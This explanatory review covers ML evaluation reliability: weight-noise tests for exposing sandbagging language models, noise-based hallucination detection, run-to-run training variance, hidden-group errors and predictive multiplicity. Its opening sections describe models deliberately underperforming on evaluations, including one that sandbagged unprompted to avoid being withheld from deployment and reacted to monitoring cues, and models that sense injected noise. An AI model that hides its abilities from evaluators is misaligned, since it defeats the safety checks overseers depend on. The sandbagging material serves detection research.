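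Suppose a model can solve 80% of the questions but deliberately fails most of them and scores 30%. Adding noise destroys its ability on 10% of the questions and its sandbagging on 60%. The model keeps 27 of the 30 points it was already scoring. It can still solve 45 of the 50 points' worth of questions it was failing on purpose, and it now answers 60% of those correctly, which adds another 27 points. Its score rises from 30% to 54%, while an honest model with the same ability falls from 80% to 72%. If the noise instead destroyed ability on 60% of the questions and sandbagging on 10%, the sandbagging model's score would fall to 14% and the test would miss its hidden ability.

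Some separate evidence suggests that behaviour added late in training is fragile. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) found that random noise in the activations weakened the effects of safety training in most of the models they tested.

### Experiments with known sandbagging

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on eight language models, the largest with about 120 billion weights. They raised σ in steps of 0.0001 from 0 to 0.01, beyond which the models became incoherent. At each step, they drew new Gaussian noise and ran the benchmark on the noisy copy. They usually repeated this sweep five times. Their measure, the improvement ratio, is the best score in a sweep divided by the score without noise.

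In most of the tests, the model was prompted to perform badly, and the control was the same model prompted to answer accurately. Two other models were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Their controls were the same models given the password.

| Models and type of sandbagging | Improvement ratio when sandbagging | Improvement ratio of the control |
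|---|---|---|
| Five smaller models, prompted | 1.18 to 10.29 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 1.56 to 2.74 | 1.00 to 1.05 |
| DeepSeek 7B, password-locked, mathematics | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, password-locked, hazardous knowledge | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Large, no instruction to underperform, mathematics | 1.52 | 1.08 |

Tice and colleagues report that noise produced a statistically significant improvement in all 17 model-benchmark pairs where the model was prompted to sandbag. They ruled out prompt length as the explanation in a separate experiment, which gave Llama-3-8B prompts that differed only in the percentage of correct answers allowed. Noise still raised the model's score by more than 10% whenever that limit was below 70%.

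The controls' ratios are slightly above 1 partly because the measure takes the best of many scores. If an honest model answers 70% of 100 questions correctly, chance gives its score a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The best of 100 independent scores would typically be between 81% and 82%, a ratio of 1.16. Noisy copies of one model aren't independent, and strong noise lowers their scores, so taking the best score should raise the ratio by less than this.

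Very large ratios need care for a different reason. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model with a ratio of 10.29 must have scored below 10% without noise. That benchmark consists of multiple-choice science questions, and random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. A model must recognise right answers to avoid them this consistently. Noise that only made it guess at random would more than double its score without restoring any ability.

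A single sweep was often enough to expose sandbagging. Overall, 82% of single sweeps beat the highest ratio from the matching controls, ranging from 61% for Llama-3-8B to 100% for the password-locked Mistral 7B. Each sweep covers about a hundred noisy copies, so these percentages are not the chance that one noisy copy will reveal anything. Tice and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the ratios from five sweeps. It distinguished sandbagging models from controls with 96% accuracy on models it had not trained on, but its accuracy was 85% with only one sweep.

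The test with Mistral Large was the most realistic. The prompt asked the model to do its best, but a file it read said that developers would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved two-thirds of 30 problems, while two noisy copies solved all 30. If a copy still had an average chance of two-thirds per problem, it would solve all 30 with a probability of at most (2/3)³⁰, about one in 190,000, so luck is a poor explanation. The original model's reasoning on a failed problem mentioned the threat to its deployment, but the reasoning of the two perfect copies never did.

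The model returned to full performance, however, when the researchers removed a single phrase from the prompt saying that someone was monitoring the answers. This was also their only example of sandbagging that nobody had requested or trained into the model.

### Gains in models that hide nothing

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team produced five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. The second team did not use weight noise. The researchers tried it only after the exercise, when they knew which models sandbagged, so even a good result would have been weak evidence that the method works in a blind test.

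They first confirmed that noise roughly doubled the scores of models prompted to underperform. They then tested the exercise's two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, which were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well, with standard deviations of about 0.116 and 0.076. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlap heavily.

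If the ratios follow bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the averages would flag about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and 36% of the others. A positive result should raise an evaluator's estimate of the chance of sandbagging from, say, 10% to only about 16%. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the results were generally not diagnostic.

The gains from noise correlated strongly (r = 0.74) with how far the model's score had fallen below that of the original Llama model on the same task, and the relationship was similar whether or not the password was given. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, Oak scored 80% with or without the password, compared with 88% for the original model. Noise improved Oak's score significantly on that test, even though nobody had trained it to hide anything there.

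These results undermine the premise that noise won't substantially raise an honest model's score. A model can underperform because of an unhelpful prompt or a side effect of training, and noise can sometimes correct that too. The improvement ratio shows that a model is underperforming, but not whether it is doing so deliberately.

The premise that sandbagging is more fragile than ability also looks less general than the earlier experiments suggested. Cedar solved 58% of a set of hacking challenges with its password and 31% without it, and its win rate at tic-tac-toe was 96% with the password and 59% without. Full recovery would have produced ratios of 1.9 and 1.6, far above the average of 1.094.

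Noise can also improve ordinary models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) studied weight noise as an alternative to further training. They made 1,000 noisy copies of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using σ = 0.005, the middle of the range that Tice and colleagues had tested. The share of copies that beat the original on a task grew with the size of the model. Most of these copies were better at one task and worse at others. This doesn't directly contradict the results from the earlier controls, which also improved by up to 14%, but it suggests that small gains will be more common in larger models.

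Some of these gains came from better reasoning and some from better formatting, such as presenting an answer in the form the grader expects. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed random number to the score of each possible next word. Combined with selecting the best variants and taking a majority vote, this also improved performance substantially on specialised tasks. A gain from noise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the noise broke a mechanism inside the model.

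*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives a further reason to expect untapped ability in honest models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić trained one fixed list of numbers per layer, which the model adds to its internal values whatever the input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about as much as a standard fine-tuning method that trains far more numbers. Random noise is much cruder than a trained adjustment, but some of it may happen to shift the internal values in a useful direction.

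### What the test is still good for

If adding noise inside a model raises its benchmark score a lot, the original score understates what the model could do after a small change. When the benchmark measures a dangerous skill, this matters whether or not the model was sandbagging. The best score among many noisy copies is partly due to luck, so the evaluator should choose the best copy on one set of questions and score it on another.

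A score that doesn't rise is weak evidence of honesty, because the noise may have damaged the ability before it disrupted the sandbagging. Tice and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem on harder tasks, which may depend on more fragile abilities. In the 2025 study, noise sometimes raised scores on tasks that require many steps, but the results were less consistent. Running hundreds of noisy copies through such tasks also takes a lot of compute.

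Where training is possible, it recovers hidden ability more dependably than noise does. Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of both sandbagging models by training them on a single correct demonstration of each task. The same training also improved some honest models, so improvement after training, like improvement under noise, doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Combining noise with training has been less successful. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes collecting 640 answers from a model with noise switched on and retraining the model on 64 of them, and calls the noise "surprisingly ineffective".

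The test also assumes that the model doesn't react to the noise itself. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of the sentences. At suitable noise levels, every model identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. The researchers did not test weight noise, which affects everything the model reads and leaves no undisturbed sentence for comparison.

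### Flagging unreliable answers

Internal noise can also help identify answers that are likely to be wrong. The user checks whether the answer stays the same under noise, rather than whether the score rises.

The usual way to detect hallucinations is to ask a language model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and distrust the answer if the replies disagree. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, argue that this misses part of the uncertainty. Slightly different weights could have fitted the training data about as well, and an answer that depends on the exact weights is less trustworthy. Adding noise to the activations approximates sampling from these plausible models. It is also fast, because a computer can process several noisy versions in one batch.

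They tested the idea on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems with Llama-2-7B-chat, asking each question ten times. For each reply, they drew noise uniformly between 0 and 0.07 and added it in layers 20 to 32. They used the same noise in all of these layers, since independent noise might partly cancel out. They then measured disagreement by the entropy of the final answers,

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the ten replies that gave answer j. H is 0 if all ten agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers, and 2.30 if all ten differ.

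The test succeeds if questions with a wrong majority answer have higher entropy than questions with a right one. In randomly chosen pairs with one question of each kind, the question with the wrong answer had higher entropy 71.6% of the time with ordinary sampling and 76.1% with added noise, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. The accuracy of the majority answer barely changed, rising from 23.6% to 24.1%, a difference of about six questions.

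Even without randomness in the choice of words, noise made wrong answers vary more than right ones. The correlation between the entropy from noise and the entropy from ordinary sampling was only 0.58, which helps explain why combining them improved the ranking. Liu and colleagues report improvements on other models and on factual questions too.

The gain of 4.6 percentage points is useful, but the method still misses many errors, including any wrong answer that stays the same in all ten replies. The gain may also differ for a more accurate model, since this one got three-quarters of the problems wrong.

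## Differences between training runs of the same model

If a developer trains the same model twice with the same data and settings, the two copies will have different weights and usually different scores. The gap in scores can be as large as the improvements researchers publish. For fully trained image classifiers, though, most of the gap is luck on a particular test set, and the copies are almost equally good on new images of the same kind. Copies can differ much more when training is unstable or when new data is unlike the training data.

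### Where the variation comes from

The seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples, the random flips and shifts of data augmentation, and the units that dropout switches off. Rounding errors can still differ between runs with the same seed. Results also vary with two steps outside the training run, which are splitting the data into training and test sets and searching for good settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment.

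In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured these sources separately on five tasks, including image classification, two language tasks and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source within training, they ran training 200 times, making new random choices for that source each time and keeping the other sources fixed. They also repeated the search for good settings 20 times with each of three search methods.

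Redrawing the data caused the most variance. The initial weights, the order of the examples, and tuning each caused about the same amount, usually less than half as much as redrawing the data. Half the variance is still about 70% of the standard deviation. Redrawing the data changed the test examples as well as the training examples, and the resulting spread was close to what chance alone would produce in a test set of that size. Much of the variance from redrawing the data may therefore reflect small test sets rather than differences between the trained models.

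Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, looked for unusually good and bad seeds by training a small image classifier with 10,000 of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The mean accuracy was 90.02% and the standard deviation 0.23 points. The worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap that Picard says could justify publication at a selective conference. But a gap this wide is expected with so many seeds, since 10,000 draws from a bell curve typically span about 7.7 standard deviations, or 1.8 points here. When Picard fine-tuned three models on the larger ImageNet data set with 50 seeds each, the gaps between the best and worst seeds were only 0.37 to 0.46 points.

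In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues tested how much variation remains when the seed is fixed. They trained each of six image classifiers 16 times under many combinations of software versions. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst of 16 runs.

| Network | Task | Seed not fixed | Seed fixed |
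|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | handwritten digits | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet5 | handwritten digits | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet56 | photographs, 10 classes | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | photographs, 100 classes | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Four of the 16 LeNet5 runs barely learned anything, which explains the 90.4-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst runs. LeNet1's accuracy ranged from 87.8% to 98.6%, a gap of 10.8 points. Most of that gap is probably due to one run that failed almost completely on a single digit, since each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set.

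Fixing the seed almost removed the variation in LeNet1, the smallest network, but made no clear difference to WRN-28-10, the largest, whose accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. Runs with the same seed can differ because the software may load data in parallel, which can change its order, and may time several methods for the same calculation and use the fastest, which can vary between runs. In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 84% of 901 researchers and practitioners did not know or were unsure whether such variation exists.

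The same 16 runs classified between 38.1% and 90.5% of camels correctly. The test set contained only 21 camels, so this gap of 52.4 points is a difference of 11 images. It is also the most extreme result among many classes and sets of runs.

### How one changed bit produces the full variation

Rounding errors can make accuracy vary between runs about as much as a new set of initial weights does. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when they varied only the initial weights, 0.25 for the order of the examples, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for rounding. Varying all four together gave 0.26, well below the √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) = 0.47 expected if the effects simply added up.

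Summers and Dinneen then removed all the randomness and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the original and altered networks differed by 0.18 points after one epoch (one pass through the training data), 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 after three. Both networks eventually reached about 90%, but they had become different models. Across many runs, one-bit changes like this produced roughly as much variation in final accuracy as any other source.

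The difference grows because each training step adjusts the weights based on their current values. Slightly different weights lead to slightly different adjustments, which can push the weights further apart. An epoch in this experiment had about 98 steps, so growth of 6% per step would multiply a difference by more than 20 million in three epochs. Once two runs have fully separated, they are as different as any two runs of that training procedure, so another source of randomness adds almost nothing to the difference.

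By contrast, a linear model trained with a suitable learning rate reaches the same lowest error from any starting point. Summers and Dinneen found that the altered linear model stayed close to the original throughout training.

Runs that differ in only one source of randomness take time to diverge. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that after one epoch on CIFAR-10, varying a single source produced 25% to 40% less variance than varying all of them. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for all sources together. Jordan also multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and trained for 128 epochs. The altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

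Fixing the seed is useful for debugging if the software is also deterministic, but it doesn't show how a typical run would perform. It also does little to make a comparison between two training methods fairer, because any change to the method alters the weights, and the two runs then diverge much as they would with different seeds.

### Whether a higher-scoring run is a better model

One run can score higher than another because its model is better or because the test set happens to contain more images that its model classifies correctly. To separate these explanations, Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for four lengths of time, with 60,000 runs at each length. After 64 epochs, the mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

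Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half and compared each network's scores on the two halves. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter of runs on one half should beat the average there by about 0.27 points. On the other half, the same runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread between runs stopped shrinking once accuracy levelled off, but luck on the test images would produce the same pattern. Jordan did find real differences between networks trained for only a few epochs. Picard's runs took just 30 seconds each, so some of those seeds may have been slightly better. Even so, choosing the highest-scoring seed would mostly select for luck.

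Fully trained networks' errors on different test images were almost independent of each other. In Jordan's 64-epoch runs, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five had a rate that differed from the one expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

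This gives a way to separate the variance on the test set from real differences in quality. Let V be the variance between runs of the error rate on n test examples, and let εᵢ be the share of runs that get example i wrong. If all errors were independent, V would equal (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). A run that is truly better makes fewer errors on many examples at once, which increases V beyond this amount. Jordan proved that an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy is

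[n/(n − 1)] × [V − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

True accuracy is accuracy on unlimited data of the same kind as the test set. Its variance between runs is the distribution-wise variance, and V is the test-set variance. For the 64-epoch networks, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors would give 0.145. The squares of these figures differ by 0.0012, so the distribution-wise standard deviation is about 0.034 points (Jordan's figure, from unrounded data, is 0.033). The table compares the test-set and distribution-wise standard deviations, in percentage points, in several of Jordan's experiments.

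| Model and test | Test-set standard deviation | Distribution-wise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, paraphrase detection | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, paraphrase detection | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Developers can rarely estimate a small distribution-wise variance, because it is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. With R runs, an estimate of V, the observed variance in test scores between runs, has a typical relative error of about √(2/R), which is 45% for ten runs and 0.6% for 60,000. Real differences in quality account for only about 5% of V for the 64-epoch networks. They account for most of it with BERT-large, so far fewer runs can show that something is wrong.

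Luck on the test set may also explain much of the 2.9-point gap that Pham and colleagues found with fixed seeds. They tested that network on only 2,500 images. At 79% accuracy, independent errors on that many images could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points, and they observed 0.7.

### Predicting the spread from a single run

When a task has only two classes, a developer can estimate the test-set variance without repeating the training. The method relies on a property that Jiang and colleagues found in trained networks. Among images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats.

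Take all the cases that a share q of the runs label positive. By this property, a share q of them really are positive, and a randomly chosen run gets each of these wrong with probability 1 − q. The other cases are negative, and a run gets each of them wrong with probability q. The overall error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). The variance between runs of the result on any one case is q(1 − q), exactly half the error rate. If errors on different cases are independent, averaging over n cases divides this variance by n:

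test-set variance ≈ error/(2n)

For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test cases, the variance is 0.05/20,000 = 0.0000025, so the standard deviation is about 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points. The formula p(1 − p)/n, which Miller uses for error bars, gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points for the same test. It is larger because it also includes uncertainty from the choice of test cases, which is the same for two runs on the same test set.

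Jordan checked the two-class formula on 511 tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. It explained 99.6% of the differences in spread between tasks. For k classes, Jordan proved only that the variance is at least error/(nk). For the 64-epoch networks, this gives a standard deviation of at least 0.07 points, about half the observed value. The two-class formula also assumes that all runs have nearly the same true accuracy, so it underestimates the variance when training is unstable.

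### Runs that really do differ

Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, and its accuracy on the test set varied by more than 15 points. The distribution-wise standard deviation was 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. Dodge and colleagues had recommended fine-tuning several times and keeping the run that does best on a separate validation set. This makes sense for BERT-large, but for BERT-base, the 15% of runs that did best on the validation set beat the average run on the test set by only 0.09 points.

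A slight rise in test-set variance can also hide a much larger rise in distribution-wise variance, the variance in true accuracy between runs. When Jordan doubled the learning rate for CIFAR-10 from its best value, the test-set standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance became five times as large. Average accuracy began to fall at the same point. Jordan suggests that the best learning rate may generally be the highest one that doesn't make runs differ in true accuracy.

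Much larger models can be unstable too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, training only a small set of added weights. They trained the same configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any difference they had measured between training methods or data sets, so they withdrew five conclusions. A 6.9-point difference between training recipes did hold up when they compared 15 separately trained models.

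Luck with the questions is unlikely to explain the low score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points, and random variation between runs on the same questions should be smaller. The low-scoring model also failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and its logic score was about 20 points lower. A single fault affected many answers, so the errors were not independent.

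Three runs are too few to measure how unstable the training is. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos read their results as roughly one collapse in every three runs, but one collapse in three runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. Some behaviour varied much less than accuracy. In all three runs the model reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

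Variance between runs can also depend on the size of the training set. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty, running each type 50 times at each of several training-set sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples. More data usually made the results more consistent, but for some networks the variance rose to a peak at an intermediate size. At the peak for a bicycle-rental dataset, the score from a single run typically differed from the 50-run average by 93.6% of that average, and had only a 5.9% chance of falling within 10% of it.

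Each repetition also drew a new training set, so the seed was not the only cause. The peaks were clearest in networks with a separate output for uncertainty, even when the prediction combined five such networks. The usual loss for these networks penalizes a wrong answer less when the predicted uncertainty is large, so training can settle on large uncertainties instead of improving the predictions. A modified loss that limits this effect made the variance much more regular, which suggests the usual loss contributed to the instability.

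A standard deviation may also give little information about the rare run that goes badly wrong. Coakley and Gundersen trained 18,600 models for *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), in 186 experiments of 100 runs each. The models classified images in 28 of the experiments and forecast time series, such as electricity and traffic data, in the other 158. The scores often did not follow a bell curve, especially in forecasting, which produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classification.

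Those bad runs probably reflect real differences in quality. If a score varies only because of thousands of independent errors, it should closely follow a bell curve, so luck on a large test set rarely produces an extreme result. Average performance was a poor guide to consistency. Coakley and Gundersen found no relationship between average score and consistency among the image classifiers, and a moderate correlation among the forecasting models. Larger image classifiers had fewer extreme runs, though their overall spread was no smaller. Smaller forecasting models had less spread but more extreme failures.

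### Equal on the usual test, different on unfamiliar data

Even when training is stable, runs can differ on data unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the distribution-wise standard deviation on five test sets. It was 0.034 points on the ordinary ImageNet test images and 0.071 on ImageNetV2, which is meant to contain the same kind of images. It was 0.179 and 0.181 points on two sets with different kinds of images, and 0.257 on a third, ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of black-and-white drawings. With that much variation, 50 runs will typically include two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than one point.

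A run that did well on one kind of unfamiliar image usually had no advantage on another. Accuracy on sketches was almost unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. The only substantial relationship was between accuracy on sketches and accuracy on a set of artistic renditions that also includes many drawings, but one accounted for only 14% of the variation in the other. A developer therefore can't identify the most robust run overall by testing on a single unfamiliar data set.

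In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and found that accuracy varied much more on some artificially corrupted images than on the ordinary test set. They found similar problems in medical imaging, language and clinical risk prediction.

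In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs in which the subject and object change places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor."

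The two sentences in each pair contain the same words, and in ordinary training data, sentences that share most of their words often follow from each other. A model that relies on this pattern can still do well on the standard test, but it will fail on nearly all the swapped pairs. Because these errors occur together, accuracy on the swapped pairs varies much more between runs than it would if the errors were independent. Averaging over a varied test set would hide most of this difference, and it can similarly hide differences in accuracy between groups of people.

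### Whether noise in training makes runs more alike

Data augmentation seems to reduce the variance between runs, although it adds randomness to training. Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments augmented the data by flipping images, shifting them by up to two pixels and covering a small square. Without augmentation, average accuracy fell to 87.5%. Lower accuracy usually means more variance, so Jordan compared these networks with others that had the same accuracy but were trained with augmentation on only a fifth of the data. The networks trained without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance between runs, so their standard deviation was nearly twice as large.

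Jordan did not find the cause, but the networks trained without augmentation gained more from being combined. A large group of them reached 91.2% accuracy together, compared with 89.8% for the networks trained on less data. This suggests that their errors overlapped less, but doesn't show how much of the extra variance came from differences in true accuracy.

Flipping and partly covering images also differs from adding Gaussian noise to every pixel, so Jordan's result may not carry over to other kinds of noise injection. Training with noise favors functions that change slowly around the training examples, which could make runs differ less, but Jordan's experiment does not test this explanation.

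The one-bit experiments suggest that drawing fresh noise at every step of a long training run should add little to the variation between runs, because changing one weight already produces nearly the full variation. Summers and Dinneen also reduced the variation by averaging a network's predictions over several altered copies of each test image, which requires no extra training but makes each prediction slower.

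## Errors concentrated in groups and individual cases

Suppose a test set has two groups, one with 95% of the cases and one with 5%, and a system is right on 98% of the large group and 58% of the small one. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 58% = 96%. In a test of 1,000 cases, it would make 19 errors in the large group and 21 in the small one. If an update raised accuracy to 99% in the large group and lowered it to 45% in the small one, overall accuracy would still rise, to 96.3%.

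Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 58%. Developers can also train a model to improve it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes GroupDRO as the standard approach. GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and it requires the developer to know which group each training example belongs to. Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low when groups are small. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups and the test has 50 cases per group, the lowest score will typically be about 82%.

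### Groups that nobody has labelled

Datasets often don't record the group that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases, on which a model may do much worse than average.

The main example is a model trained to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. One of these is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain, and then labelled the test images by whether a drain was visible.

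The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. (If all three figures used the same comparison images, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, so the images may have differed slightly.) The model had apparently learned to recognise the drain, which is a treatment for pneumothorax. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

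A second model detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of them. But it found only 91.1% of cervical fractures, a less common type. Based on the published rates, it missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and about 7 of those were among the 81 cervical ones.

A low score for a group can also come from bad labels. On X-rays of limbs and joints, a model's AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. But the data set's labels marked only 60% of the cases with that disease as abnormal, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been correct.

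Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden groups. Experts can list and label the important subtypes in advance, but will miss any they don't think of. They can also review the model's errors, but may not notice a pattern in a rare group. Software can also sort the images into clusters by the model's internal values. In the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 84% of the pneumothorax cases in a low-error cluster and 17% in a high-error one, but in the limb X-rays, clustering barely separated the known groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training makes networks discard differences that don't help with the label. Their internal values may therefore not preserve the difference that defines the group.

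### Groups vary more between runs

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined how scores for individual groups change when training is repeated. They trained each image classifier ten times (five on ImageNet), varying the seed, the rounding errors or both. The standard deviation of overall accuracy was never above 0.91 points, and for a ResNet-18 it was below 0.3. But when they measured the ResNet-18's accuracy on each class separately, the standard deviation for the most variable class was 4 times the overall figure on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100.

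Zhuang and colleagues found the same pattern with a model that detects a yes-or-no attribute in photographs of celebrities. The standard deviation of accuracy was 3.3 times as high for older people as it was overall. For men, the false negative rate (the share of positive cases the model misses) varied 4.6 times as much as it did overall. The researchers link this to the training data, in which only 1,387 of the 24,267 positive examples were men.

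Small groups may vary more simply because they contain fewer test cases. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of a group's accuracy is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set and a hundredth of the CIFAR-100 test set, so the standard deviation for a class would be about 3.2 times that of the whole test set in CIFAR-10 and 10 times in CIFAR-100.

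The published ratios are also the largest among all the classes, and ten runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation. Even if every class varied by the same amount, the largest of 10 class estimates would typically be about 1.3 times the true value, and the largest of 100 about 1.6 times. That raises the expected ratios to about 4 for 10 classes and 16 for 100. Harder classes also vary more, and the overall standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so even a ratio of 23 is not strong evidence of any other effect.

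For the celebrity photographs, the same calculation gives 4.2 for men's false negatives and 2.1 for older people's accuracy, if the test set has the same proportions as the training set. The 2.1 is well below the reported 3.3, but a ratio of two standard deviations from ten runs each has a typical error of about a third.

The study's main comparison doesn't account for group size, so it doesn't answer the objection. It shows that one run's score for a small group is unreliable, as with the 21 camels in the test by Pham and colleagues, but not that some runs would do better on new cases from that group. Jordan found that most of the variation in overall accuracy was luck on the test set, and his formula for separating that luck from real differences between runs could be applied to each group. Such differences can occur, as they did between the BERT models tested on swapped sentences.

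Chance variation in a single run can also look like discrimination. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained many models on random resamples of the same data. One data set was COMPAS, a collection of US criminal records that researchers use to predict reoffending. Individual models had very different error rates for different groups, but much of the difference disappeared on average. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the average gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was about 2 points. Cooper and colleagues think many larger gaps in the literature come from testing only a handful of models. A substantial gap between men and women remained in an older income data set.

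### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Two runs can have the same accuracy in every group and still give different answers for the same person. In Zhuang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the standard deviation of overall accuracy across runs was at most 0.1 percentage points, but two runs typically disagreed on about 15% of the images.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define predictive multiplicity as the existence of models that perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions. Their first measure of it, ambiguity, is the share of people for whom at least one competing model disagrees with the best model. Their second, discrepancy, is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the best model with a single competitor.

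Their smallest example has 100 people in four groups of 25, and four models that each get a different group wrong. All four models are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. For every person, one model disagrees with the other three, so the ambiguity is 100%.

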